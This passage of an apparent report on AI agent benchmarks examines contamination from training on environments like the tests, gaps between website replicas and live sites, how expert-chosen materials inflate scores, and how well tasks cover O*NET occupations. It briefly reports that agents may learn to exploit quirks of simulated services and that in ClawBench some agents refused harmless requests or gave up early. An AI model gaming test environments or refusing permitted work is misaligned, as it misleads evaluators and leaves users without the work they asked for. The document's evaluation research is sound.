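where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Five models are far too few to establish that the two abilities are unrelated, especially as all five are strong and the developers ran some of the tests themselves. But a company that plans to connect an agent to its systems through programming interfaces should not choose one by its OSWorld score.

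### Training on environments that resemble the test

Developers now train models in simulated workplaces much like the ones in the benchmarks. In the simplest case of overfitting, a model sees the test tasks during training and learns the answers. OSWorld 2.0's tasks, websites and recordings of agents' attempts are public, which lets outsiders check the scoring but also makes it easier for the test tasks to end up in training data. OSWorld 2.0 warns that agents may learn to exploit peculiarities of the simulated services over time. AutomationBench's leaderboard uses private tasks, which prevents memorisation, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar requests in a similar simulated company.

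OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra received "targeted training for professional environments", but doesn't describe the environments. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score on Artificial Analysis's general index of model ability rose only from 60.9 to 61.2. Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on that index, with 65.7, but ten points lower on AutomationBench. Training that improved a specific kind of work without much effect on general ability would produce this pattern. But Astra also made large gains on tests of mathematics and scientific computing, so the index may miss some of its improvement. OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without the professional environments to measure their effect.

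A comparison of that kind exists for small models. OpenWebRL-4B began as a copy of a model that had learned from examples of web tasks, and its developers then trained it further by trial and error on 2,102 tasks across 704 live websites. *WebHarbor* gives the results before and after this extra training:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (live websites) | 60.2% | 74.1% |
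| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 47.0% | 67.0% |
| WebArena (simulated websites, 226 tasks) | 26.1% | 20.4% |
| WebHarbor (simulated websites, 306 tasks) | 29.1% | 19.7% |

The first two rows suggest that the model became a much better web agent, but the last two suggest that it became worse at some other tasks. The drop on WebArena could be due to chance, but the drop on WebHarbor probably isn't, since it is about 2.7 standard errors. The results probably differ because live-website tests consist mostly of looking things up, while many tasks on the simulated sites require the agent to log in or change a record.

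Training in simulated environments does not have to be this narrow, since a similar model trained on WebHarbor's copies also improved on live websites. Even narrow training is useful to a company that uses the benchmark's programs for the same tasks, because it gets roughly the ability that the score indicates. The score is misleading for programs and tasks that the model has not practised. To measure by how much, testers would need business software that no developer could have copied and tasks that they had never released.

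## From copied websites to live ones

A replica, or controlled copy of a website, stays the same until someone resets it, while a live site can change overnight, load slowly or block automated visitors. The fourth premise in the argument from scores to automation is that an agent that succeeds on a replica will also succeed on the live site. In several experiments, capable agents scored lower on live sites than on replicas. The size of the drop varied widely, and faults in the live tests may explain part of it.

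### What a replica leaves out

Many websites try to block bots, for example with CAPTCHAs, puzzles that people can solve more easily than programs. *WebHarbor*, a collection of website replicas released in November 2026, reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Live content also changes, and about 22% of the tasks in WebVoyager, an older test on 15 live websites, were out of date. One asks for a flight on 15 March 2024.

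Replicas solve both problems, but they remove difficulties that an agent would face at work. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates test websites automatically and adds pop-up advertisements, cookie notices and slow loading, because most controlled test sites lack them. But the sites are static files without a server behind them, so they cannot reproduce prices that change by the second, two people editing the same record, or a transaction that fails halfway and has to be reversed. The last two can easily happen in business software.

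Some replicas also skip the login step. WebArena normally starts with the agent already logged in. When WebHarbor instead required agents to log in with a password given in the instructions, the scores of four small models fell by 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points. A company's login may be harder, since it may also require a code sent to an employee's phone.

Mistakes on a replica also have no lasting consequences, whereas on a live site someone has to cancel an order for the wrong laptop.

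Replicas can also have faults that live sites do not. WebHarbor used AI coding agents to build its copies and volunteers to check them. In a pilot study of 26 sites, 13 had visual faults, such as images that did not match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that did nothing. The volunteers had the coding agents repair such faults over two or three rounds of review per site. The finished copies still replace some features, including interactive maps, with simpler versions.

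### The same websites, copied and live

WebHarbor has 153 website replicas and 3,518 tasks. The replicas contain only the pages, records and functions that the tasks need, since copying a whole shop the size of Amazon would be impractical. They also include plausible wrong answers, so that an agent cannot succeed by choosing the only search result.

They compared four agents on WebVoyager's live websites and on replicas of the same sites:

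| Agent's model | Live websites | Replicas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | +4.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | +10.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | +18.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | +10.2 points |

Every agent scored higher on the replicas than on the live sites, and the four agents ranked in the same order on both. This is some evidence that replicas can rank agents correctly, but four agents are too few to establish much. There are 24 ways to order them, so even if the two sets of scores were unrelated, the orders would match about 4% of the time. The correlation between the scores is 0.80, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to nearly 1.

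The size of the gap between agents also matters to anyone choosing one. Orchard-4B and GPT-5.1 are less than four points apart on the replicas, but Orchard-4B leads by 18 points on the live sites.

It is also unclear whether the agents did exactly the same tasks in both settings, because *WebHarbor* describes only the sites as the same. The tasks probably overlapped a lot, since the developers started from WebVoyager's tasks and told the coding agents to reuse the suitable ones word for word. But they also asked for new tasks, and if these were easier or harder than the old ones, they would have affected the gap.

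*WebHarbor* attributes the higher scores to the absence of outdated content and blocked access. If that is right, much of the gap has little bearing on how agents would perform at work. An employer would not ask for a flight on a date that has passed, and a company can give an agent access to its own systems. But blocking is still a serious obstacle when an agent has to use other companies' websites.

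But blocking may not explain the whole gap. Qwen3-VL-4B's live score of 52.6% also appears in a table that excludes invalid attempts, such as those stopped by a CAPTCHA. If this comparison also excludes them, the model's ten-point gap must have other causes, such as outdated tasks, differences between the task sets or live pages that are harder to use. Distinguishing these causes would require running identical, up-to-date tasks in both settings and recording why each attempt failed.

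### Training on replicas

The strongest evidence in favour of simulation comes from training. OpenWebRL-4B, the small model that practised on live websites, has a counterpart called WebHarbor-4B. Its developers started from the same earlier model and used the same training method and harness, but had it practise 2,288 tasks on 123 replicas instead. On live websites, the model trained on replicas did better:

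| Model | WebVoyager (live) | Online-Mind2Web (live) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.2% | 47.0% |
| Trained on live websites | 74.1% | 67.0% |
| Trained on replicas | 81.2% | 70.4% |

The WebVoyager result is more convincing than the Online-Mind2Web result. WebHarbor-4B had not trained on replicas of any of WebVoyager's 15 websites, and its lead of 7.1 points is about three standard errors if most of the 643 tasks were scored. Its lead on Online-Mind2Web is small enough to be due to chance, and all 123 training replicas were copies of websites in that test, although the tasks were different.

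Replicas may be better for training than live sites because a model can log in, make a booking and cancel it thousands of times on them without bothering anyone. WebHarbor-4B also beat the live-trained model by 28.8% to 20.4% on WebArena, whose websites other researchers built. Its largest gain there was on transactions.

The comparison has weaknesses. WebHarbor's developers took the live-trained model's scores on the live tests from that model's paper, so the websites may have changed between those runs and their own. They also trained only one model.

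More importantly for office work, none of Online-Mind2Web's 300 live tasks requires a login, and only one of WebVoyager's 643 does. The results therefore show that practice on replicas can improve an agent's searches on live websites, but not that an agent trained on a replica of an accounting program could post invoices correctly in a live one.

The live scores also exclude invalid attempts, including those blocked by CAPTCHAs. That is reasonable when comparing training methods, but for a user, a blocked task is still a failure. If bot detection stopped 38% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, and the rest were no easier or harder than average, WebHarbor-4B's score of 70.4% would mean it completed about 44% of all the tasks (0.62 × 70.4).

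### Harder tasks on live websites

*WebChoreArena* tests tedious jobs, such as adding up the comments on the top 40 posts in a forum. Three models attempted 532 tasks on simulated websites and another 70 on live ones.

| Model | Simulated websites (532 tasks) | Live websites (70 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% |

On the live tasks, the two stronger models scored only about two-thirds as high as they did on the simulated ones. GPT-5's drop is too large to be due to chance, but the live tasks were different and may have been harder. The designers also found that many live sites blocked the agents and that frequent content changes made the answers hard to verify. People scored 50.2% on the simulated tasks, but there was no human score on the live tasks, which would have helped show whether the tasks or the websites caused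 the drop.

The models again ranked in the same order, but the live test has too few tasks to separate the top two. GPT-5 completed 22 tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Testing whether an agent can change something on a live website is harder, because a successful attempt might buy a product or send a job application. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by intercepting the agent's final submission. For each of 153 tasks on 144 live platforms, a person first completed the task while software recorded the network request that would submit the final form. When an agent later tried to send the matching request, a browser extension saved its contents and blocked it. The agent therefore used the real website for every step before submission. An AI judge then compared the agent's attempt with the person's.

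The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. All eight models failed the same 68 tasks, each of which a person had completed. Zhang and colleagues had left out some of the hardest cases, such as websites that require a code from the user's phone.

Bot detection and verification systems stopped many attempts. Some agents refused harmless requests or gave up early, and GPT-5.4 averaged only 13 actions per task. With six of the eight models, many failed attempts reached the final confirmation page, but the agent never submitted the form. Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure because the user had asked for the whole task, but an employer might prefer an agent that stops and asks for approval before it spends money.

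Zhang and colleagues contrast these results with the much higher scores that the same models achieve on controlled tests such as OSWorld and WebArena. But those tests use different tasks and harnesses, and no replica of ClawBench's websites exists for comparison. The results show that agents from early 2026 often failed at everyday transactions on live websites, but not how much of the difficulty came from the websites being live.

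### Pop-ups, failed clicks and new layouts

Researchers can isolate some effects of live websites by adding them to a replica one at a time. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites for *StressWeb* and ran eight models on the same 149 tasks under seven conditions. The averages below cover all eight models and include partial credit.

| Condition | Average share of checks passed | Fall from clean site |
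|---|---|---|
| Clean site | 53.9% | – |
| Hidden, redundant or misleading page code | 49.9% | 4.0 points |
| Random failure of 35% of actions | 46.2% | 7.7 points |
| Moved, resized or rotated text and buttons | 45.8% | 8.1 points |
| Pop-up windows | 43.0% | 10.9 points |
| Some clicks must be double clicks, with a notice | 31.3% | 22.6 points |
| Some clicks must be double clicks, without a notice | 26.2% | 27.7 points |

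People passed every check under all seven conditions and needed at most about three extra steps on average. Pop-ups are common on live websites, so the 10.9-point drop they caused is probably the most relevant. The double-click rule caused the largest drops, but few websites work that way. A 35% failure rate is also far worse than most people would tolerate from a website. These figures show which disturbances agents handle badly, but they don't measure how much worse agents would do on a typical live site.

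Websites also change more slowly, through redesigns. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) gave an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop six interfaces each, modelled on different periods of web design, while keeping the tasks and data the same. One small model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, scored between 2.6% and 21.4% depending on the interface when it worked from labelled screenshots, and between 20.4% and 27.8% when it read the page's HTML instead. Redesigns often change a page's appearance more than its underlying code, which may explain why the scores varied less with HTML.

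Another small model, Qwen-3 4B, got worse at using a modern design after training only on the oldest one. Its score on the modern design fell from 18.8% to 9.7%, while it scored 23.0% on the oldest. When Ishmam and Marino trained it on five designs instead, its score on the sixth rose from 23.0% to 29.7%. A company that trains an agent on one version of a supplier's website could therefore lose some of the benefit when the supplier redesigns it. All the models in these experiments were small and started with low scores, so the best current agents may handle redesigns much better.

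### Ranking agents and predicting success rates

Replicas are more useful for ranking agents than for predicting how often they will succeed on live sites. The rankings in *WebHarbor* and *WebChoreArena* did not change, and those in *StressWeb* changed little under the more realistic disturbances. Spearman's rank correlation between the eight models' scores on the clean site and their scores under disturbance is 0.90 for pop-ups and 0.93 for altered layouts, but only 0.73 for unannounced double clicks. Even with pop-ups, GPT-5.2 dropped from fourth place to sixth, so a small lead on a clean site is not a reliable reason to choose an agent.

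Yuan and colleagues offer weaker support. They note that the leading models rank in a similar order on another browser test, but they did not formally study whether scores on their generated sites predict scores elsewhere.

Rankings are less likely to hold when the live task requires behaviour that the replica does not test. GPT-5.4 scored 37.0% on SaaS-Bench, ahead of Qwen 3.6 Plus at 29.9%. On ClawBench, the older Qwen 3.5 completed 40 tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 10. The tasks, harnesses and settings differed, so the use of live websites may not explain the reversal. But a company that chose GPT-5.4 for its SaaS-Bench score would have chosen poorly for ClawBench's tasks, at least in that harness.

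Success rates do not carry over nearly as well. The gap between replicas and live sites varies too much between agents for testers to measure it once and subtract it from later scores. In WebHarbor, the average gap for three of the four agents is 8.2 points, which would predict a live score of 66.5% for the fourth, GPT-5.1. Its actual score was 55.9%, so the correction would still leave an error of 10.6 points, which is larger than the correction itself.

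An agent's success rate also varies between live tests, so no single test gives its true rate. According to results collected in *WebHarbor*, GPT-5 scored 90.6% on WebVoyager and 57.7% on Online-Mind2Web, which both use live websites. That difference is larger than any of the four gaps between replicas and live sites. The choice of tasks and the strictness of the judge can evidently affect the score at least as much as whether the website is live.

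### Company systems

Most of this evidence comes from websites for the general public. WebHarbor's replicas include Airbnb, Amazon and ESPN, with a few sites that people also use at work, such as GitHub and Microsoft Azure. ClawBench covers mainly everyday purchases, bookings and applications. None of these studies runs the same tasks on a company's internal system and on a copy of it, so their figures cannot be applied directly to payroll or customer records.

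The gap could be smaller for company systems. An employer can give the agent its own account and exempt it from bot detection, and internal software has no advertisements. WorkArena already runs on a vendor's real platform, which avoids an inaccurate copy, but its tasks do not use a working company's live records.

Other differences could widen the gap. Colleagues may change a record while the agent is working on it, permissions may vary between departments, and a wrong payment may be hard to recover. A company could measure the effect by giving an agent the same invoices in a sandbox and in the live system, using software to block the final payment in the live system, as in ClawBench. The company would also have to block or reverse earlier changes, because a business task often alters several records before the last click. Zhang and colleagues excluded such tasks because their method can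 safely block only one final request.

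## What domain experts can and cannot guarantee

The fifth premise in the argument from scores to automation is that a test's tasks and materials resemble those of a workplace. Even a perfect copy of a company's software wouldn't ensure this, because it would contain only the records and files that someone chose to put there. Benchmark designers often defend the premise by pointing out that experts in the occupation took part. Taking part can mean any of four jobs: proposing tasks, assembling the materials that the agent will work with, checking that each task is plausible and solvable, and grading the results. An accountant with twenty years' experience has a large advantage over an outsider in some of these jobs and a much smaller one in others.

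### Who proposes the tasks

Practitioners know which requests come up at work, what finished work looks like and which mistakes cause trouble later. They had only a small part in *OSWorld 2.0*, although its tasks are meant to reflect real professional workflows. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. To learn a field, the annotators watched YouTube tutorials, read official documentation and experimented with the software. They took task ideas from Reddit discussions, tutorials and their own work experience, then built the files, environment and scoring. A second annotator checked each draft for feasibility, overlap with other tasks and ambiguous scoring.

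The designers also tried three other sources of tasks. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but were too expensive to use at scale. Questionnaires were quick to send out but yielded few usable tasks, because respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely answered follow-up questions. A language model proposed tasks quickly but invented unrealistic files and strung together unrelated steps. Even the interviewed practitioners only described typical workflows and did not attempt the tasks, supply files or check the scoring.

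Domain expertise matters little for an expense claim or a visa form, which most educated adults can judge, but it matters more for the benchmark's tasks in circuit design or medical imaging. Someone who has learned a circuit-design program from tutorials can tell whether the program can perform each step, but may not know that a manufacturer would reject the finished design.

Annotators and experts can't easily predict how hard a task will be for an agent. Two annotators timed each OSWorld 2.0 task to estimate how long it would take a skilled person. Of the tasks they estimated at under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for agents (an average partial score above 70%), while 44.4% were hard (below 30%). An expert who chooses a mix of easy and difficult tasks may therefore give agents a very different mix.

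### A company rebuilt from its records

A domain expert usually knows which files and records a task requires. But an expert who gives the agent only those has already done part of the work, because an employee would have had to find them. Many benchmarks supply such a selection, including GDPval, where the experts who write the tasks also choose the reference files.

In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured how much such a selection changes agents' scores. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical firm, which they call PharmaCo, from records donated by a real company, and rewrote the records so that none matched a real product or person. They could separately set the version of the company's materials, the date, and the employee's "seat" (the job and its permissions). The date and the seat determined what an agent could see. They added the tasks only after they had built the company.

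Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, separately turned events from the company's history into tasks. They then merged their versions into one set of eight, which included an audit of a supplier's change and a shelf-life assessment. For every task, each expert picked the materials an agent would need from what the company already had, without adding, renaming or summarising anything. The median selection was nine files. In four of the tasks, the employee could see 775 files, and the experts chose about 1% of them.

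Three agents, based on Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted each task four times with everything the employee could see and twice with each expert's selection, for a total of 192 runs. The instructions, time limits and 72 scoring criteria were the same in both conditions.

| | Everything the employee could see | Expert's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Criteria for which the agent read the needed evidence | 72.8% | 90.4% |
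| Criteria passed when the agent had read the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Files and records read per run | 28.6 | 15.2 |
| Tool calls before first reaching the evidence | 12.1 | 7.8 |

An agent counted as having read the evidence only if it opened every document in at least one set sufficient for the criterion. Seeing a document's filename in a list did not count as opening it.

The pass rate was 8.7 percentage points lower when agents had to work with all the materials. The 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points, so the true effect could be small or almost twice as large as the estimate. The effect on access to evidence is clearer, with a drop of 17.6 points and an interval from 10.3 to 24.3.

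### Why the scores fell

Agents might do worse in the full company because they fail to find the right documents, or because the extra material confuses them even after they have found them. Hua and Lian's counts make it possible to separate the two. Let a be the share of criteria for which the agent read the evidence, p₁ the pass rate with the evidence and p₀ the pass rate without it. Then

pass rate = a × p₁ + (1 − a) × p₀

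Everything the employee could see: 0.729 × 0.842 + 0.271 × 0.232 ≈ 0.677

Expert's selection: 0.904 × 0.827 + 0.096 × 0.222 ≈ 0.769

(These totals differ slightly from the table because they are raw counts and leave out the few cases where the logs were unclear.)

Now suppose that agents in the full company had found the evidence as often as they did in the experts' selections, but had otherwise performed as before:

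0.904 × 0.842 + 0.096 × 0.232 ≈ 0.78

Before rounding, the result is 78.4%, or 10.7 points above the actual rate. Better access therefore accounts for a little more than the whole 9.2-point gap. The difference of about −1.5 points comes from agents doing slightly worse with the experts' selections once they had the evidence.

This calculation does not prove that access caused the gap. Nobody assigned the evidence to agents at random, and documents that are hard to find may belong to criteria that are hard to pass anyway. But the explanation is plausible, and a result from another field supports it. When *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of scientific agents, added distracting files to its tasks, the agents took more steps but produced work of almost the same quality.

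A test that supplies the right nine files therefore doesn't measure the ability to find them, which much office work requires. It can still be as realistic as a test that uses the full company, because a manager who wants a report checked will often attach it to the request, and a company can give an agent an index of its documents. The experts' selections fairly represent tasks that come with the necessary files, and the full company fairly represents the rest.

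In one task, validation defense, the agents' pass rate fell from 78.7% in the full company to 65.7% with the experts' selections, although agents found the listed evidence equally often in both conditions. When they had the evidence, they passed 92.9% of the criteria in the full company but only 78.6% with the selections. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts left out related records that an agent needs to make sense of the evidence. Experts could easily make this mistake, because after ten years in a field they may not notice how much background they bring to a document. But this is one task with nine criteria, so chance may also have played a part.

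### Gaps between agents

All three agents passed more criteria with the experts' selections, but they did not benefit equally.

| Agent's model | Everything the employee could see | Expert's selection | Gain in criteria passed | Gain in access to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.5% | 85.8% | +6.2 points | +12.8 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 65.3% | 78.1% | +12.8 points | +17.5 points |
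| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 66.7% | +6.9 points | +22.3 points |

The agents ranked in the same order overall, but Claude's lead over Grok shrank from 14.2 points to 7.7, and Grok's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol roughly doubled. A company choosing between Claude and Grok might decide that a 7.7-point lead doesn't justify a higher price, even though the lead would be much larger in its own offices.

Hua and Lian conclude that Claude's lead over Grok comes largely from being better at finding evidence, but this cannot explain every difference between the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol's access to evidence improved the most, which should have raised its score by about 14 points at the average pass rates with and without evidence. It gained only half that, so it seems to have had trouble both finding and using the evidence. The agents also ran in three different harnesses, which may differ in how well they search files.

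### Disagreement between the two experts

Hua and Lian also compared the two experts' selections with each other. Replacing one expert's selection with the other's changed the pass rate on a task by 6.6 percentage points on average, about a third of the 19.8-point gap between the strongest and weakest agents in the full company. They argue that reasonable experts can change a score substantially through the materials they choose.

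Their data do not support this well. The 6.6 points are an average of absolute differences, so chance alone will make the figure greater than zero. In three of the eight tasks, the two experts had picked exactly the same files. For one of these, the shelf-life assessment, which had seven files, the published figures imply that agents passed 66.7% of the criteria in the first expert's environment and 80.0% in the second's. That 13.3-point gap is the largest for any task.

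A rough calculation shows how large a difference to expect from chance. If agents pass each criterion with probability 0.77, independently of the others, and each selection has n scored criteria, the average gap between two identical selections is about

√(2/π) × √(2 × 0.77 × 0.23 / n)

For a typical task, n is 54 (nine criteria, three agents and two runs each), which gives an expected gap of 6.5 points. The average over all eight tasks is about 6.7 points, almost exactly the gap Hua and Lian observed. Chance could contribute less than this, because agents nearly always pass some criteria and nearly always fail others, or more, because failures within a run tend to cluster. Either way, the experiment was too small to show whether the choice of expert affects scores.

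The selections are better evidence that experts disagree. In the other five tasks, the files both experts chose made up 70% to 83% of the files either chose. For a task about a response to an authority, the second expert's first selection left out a document that all 14 criteria required. A check before the runs revealed the omission, and the expert added the file. Merging the two sets of tasks had slightly changed some of them, which may be why the file was missing. Without the check, agents would probably have failed nearly every criterion in that environment, and their low scores would have looked like a lack of ability.

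### How far the result applies

PharmaCo is a single company in an industry that produces unusually large amounts of documentation. An employee at a small design agency might have far less to search through. Hua and Lian's estimate also rests on only eight tasks, although the difference stays between 6.4 and 11.8 points when any one of them is left out. Nobody changed files while an agent was working, whereas colleagues in a real company would.

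The agents in WorkWorlds opened files and queried records directly instead of clicking through web pages. Searching hundreds of documents in a browser takes many more steps, so a browser agent might lose more than 8.7 points. But business programs have search boxes and filters that a folder of files lacks, which could make the loss smaller.

The comparison also covers only two extremes, one with about 1% of the files and the other with all of them. A benchmark that included fifty plausible but irrelevant documents would probably produce a score in between. The scores are shares of criteria passed, so they do not show how much less often agents would complete whole tasks.

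### What reviewers catch and miss

An expert who carries out a task by hand can establish that a solution exists. It is harder to judge whether the task is realistic and whether the scoring would accept every reasonable solution.

Expert review can still remove many bad tasks. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, a test based on real bugs and feature requests in open-source software. Three engineers independently checked each problem for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Experts also find problems that automatic checks miss. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes a system that builds programming benchmarks automatically. When engineers examined 30 of the tasks it had accepted, they rated six as poor, mostly because the descriptions were unclear or incomplete. They also considered five of 58 verdicts wrong,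 all because the agent had failed for omitting details that the task never mentioned.

Even careful review leaves many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers each re-examined 138 of the 500 verified problems, which one of OpenAI's models had often failed to solve. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. That is at least 16% of a set in which three experts had already approved each problem. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the description did not give. A reviewer can easily overlook this when reading the description next to the official solution, which uses the right name.

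Reviewers also disagree about which tasks are unrealistic. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated organisations for a working day, in roles such as television programming director. AI coding agents wrote thousands of candidate tasks, and the researchers kept 100. Two reviewers judged 99 of these. Both considered the situation realistic in 82 tasks and unrealistic in three, and they disagreed about the other 14. They agreed 86% of the time, but mostly because they rated nearly every situation realistic. When one reviewer called a situation unrealistic, the other agreed only 30% of the time, so a single reviewer would have missed many of the tasks that the other doubted.

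After the researchers fixed the problems those reviewers raised, an AI agent searched the tasks for further weaknesses. A quality-control team upheld 209 of the agent's 367 findings. Some of these may have been minor, but they show that two human reviewers per task can overlook many weaknesses.

Professionals can tell benchmark designers more after doing the tasks than after only reading them. Barres and colleagues recruited 54 people who worked in business and finance, and had them complete 254 simulated workdays across 36 tasks. On average, they rated the realism at 3.8 out of 5. They also explained 286 of the checks they had failed, and said they would definitely or probably have met 204 of these in their own jobs. For the other 82, the benchmark's standard may be higher than the job's, or these people may not do that part of the job well. Benchmark designers could use such answers to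 find standards that practitioners do not recognise.

Experts may also have reviewed an earlier draft of a benchmark rather than the final version. For *OfficeTown* (2026), 71 experts in eight fields worked on 1,051 candidate tasks and more than 32,000 scoring criteria. The final benchmark has 406 tasks, and its designers acknowledge that later changes to the tasks and criteria received no further human review. Barres and colleagues' reviewers also worked on earlier versions of the tasks.

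### What experts can tell from a result

An expert can spot a serious error that a fixed rule would miss, but audits of WebArena and similar tests show that specialists often disagree about whether an agent succeeded. Deciding what to look for is part of the difficulty. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, experts wrote the scoring criteria and an independent expert agreed with 93.9% of them, although accepting a sensible list is easier than writing the same list independently.

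Different lists of criteria can produce different scores. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) used a language model to write three separate sets of criteria for each programming task. An agent's score varied about four times as much between sets as it did when a judge repeatedly graded the same work with one set. Human experts might be more consistent than the model, but the result suggests that benchmark designers should test the criteria as well as the grading.

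Shared criteria do not remove disagreement among experts. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), experts had a written description of every score level but still applied different assumptions and thresholds. They may really disagree about what makes a business idea good, in which case a single "correct" score would hide that disagreement.

Experts sometimes cannot decide how to grade an item. In *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on analyzing microscope images, an expert graded 20 runs and skipped 15% of the 1,273 items. Some items did not apply, such as whether the agent had respected the user's restrictions when the user had set none. Five of the runs had almost entirely wrong results, with outcome scores below 0.1 out of 1, but the expert scored the agent's process between 0.74 and 0.82. An agent can follow a professional procedure and write a professional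 report but still get the wrong answer, so a benchmark that relies on experts to grade the process also needs an independent check of the result.

### Ways to improve the materials

Hua and Lian recommend that benchmark designers report how they selected the materials and, where possible, test whether scores change when someone else selects them. Reporting takes little effort, and readers need to know who chose the files, whether that person had seen the scoring criteria, and how many other files an employee could have opened. These details would show whether the score reflects the work of finding information, though they would not make the test more realistic. *OSWorld 2.0* sets a good example by reporting who wrote its tasks, which lets readers judge how much expertise went into them.

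Using several independent experts costs much more. WorkWorlds took about 110 hours of expert time, at $120 an hour, for eight tasks. That is about $1,650 per task, including checks of the grading. At the same rate, expert time for a benchmark of 100 tasks would cost about $165,000. Designers could save money by having a second expert choose materials for only a sample of tasks. They would also have to run each selection several times to distinguish real differences between experts from chance differences like the one in the shelf-life task.

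Another approach is to build the workplace before writing the tasks, as Hua and Lian did. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), experts in banking, consulting and law acted out 33 fictional projects. They played partners, analysts and customers, sent each other emails, and produced spreadsheets and slides. The resulting files include materials that no single task needs, and the agent has to search through them. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) uses larger collections, with between 1,379 and 11,020 files per worker, including outdated versions of the same document. Both benchmarks make the agent search for the relevant files, which a small selection of files would not, though invented files may still be unrealistically tidy.

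Another advantage of tasks drawn from records of real events is that somebody needed the work done. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 200 tasks for *DuMateBench* from users' sessions on a commercial agent platform. For each task, they chose a request and restored the user's files to their state just before it. They discarded the task if they could not recover an essential file. Human reviewers checked that the rewritten instruction kept the scope of the original request and that nothing from the original solution remained. As with EnterpriseClawBench, the sample is limited to work that people had already decided to give to an agent.

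Tasks taken from real records can still be unfair tests. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, takes its tasks from the history of real software projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The original descriptions were part of long discussions between colleagues, who could ask each other what they meant, and the tests were written for one particular solution. Office records have the same weakness. An email asking someone to "please fix the Henderson invoice as we discussed" makes sense only to someone who was in the discussion.

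Turning such records into tasks therefore still requires people who understand the work. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 broken tasks, while AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200. The engineers were especially likely to notice tests that checked too little, which they reported as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

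PharmaCo's files, like EnterpriseClawBench's tasks, remain private, so other researchers cannot check the experts' choices. They can repeat the method with a different company, because Hua and Lian have released their scores, analysis code and a fictional sample company.

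## How much of knowledge work the tasks cover

The sixth premise in the argument from scores to automation is that the tasks, taken together, represent the work. Even if experts make every task in a benchmark realistic, the whole set may not represent a profession. A hundred realistic expense claims, for example, would be poor evidence about the rest of an accountant's job. Testing this premise requires a list of what people do at work, and researchers most often use one from the US government.

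### Mapping benchmarks onto occupations

The US Department of Labor maintains O\*NET, a database that lists the tasks workers perform in each occupation. An accountant's tasks, for example, include preparing adjusting journal entries. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) counts 18,797 task statements in the 2025 release. Most have an importance score, the average of survey respondents' ratings on a five-point scale. O\*NET also lists 41 general work activities, such as getting information, that apply across occupations.

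Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared O\*NET with 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They sampled the larger benchmarks. GPT-5 labeled each task, based on its instruction, with every occupational category and work activity that applied. On a sample of 90 tasks, the labels from GPT-5 and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

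They then calculated each benchmark's coverage:

coverage = distinct categories with at least one task / all categories

The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of O\*NET's 23 job families and 41 work activities:

| Benchmark | Job families covered (of 23) | Work activities covered (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | 6 (26.1%) | 9 (22.0%) |
| OSWorld | 7 (30.4%) | 19 (46.3%) |
| TheAgentCompany | 7 (30.4%) | 23 (56.1%) |
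| WebArena | 9 (39.1%) | 18 (43.9%) |
| GDPval | 11 (47.8%) | 24 (58.5%) |
| All 43 benchmarks | 13 (56.5%) | 35 (85.4%) |

Some of the 23 job families consist mostly of physical labour, which a browser test need not cover, so a low percentage is not necessarily a fault.

### Why one task is enough

High percentages are harder to defend because one task is enough to count a whole job family as covered. WebVoyager, whose tasks mostly involve looking things up on public websites, covers as many job families as TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm with tasks in finance, personnel and project management.

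A better measure would compare how the tasks and the work are distributed. If tᵢ is the share of a benchmark's tasks in category i and wᵢ is that category's share of the work, their overlap is

overlap = min(t₁, w₁) + min(t₂, w₂) + … + min(tₙ, wₙ)

Suppose the work divides equally among four job families, and a benchmark has 97 programming tasks and one task in each of the other three. Its coverage is 100%, but its overlap is only 28% (0.25 + 3 × 0.01). A benchmark with 25 tasks in each family would score 100% on both measures.

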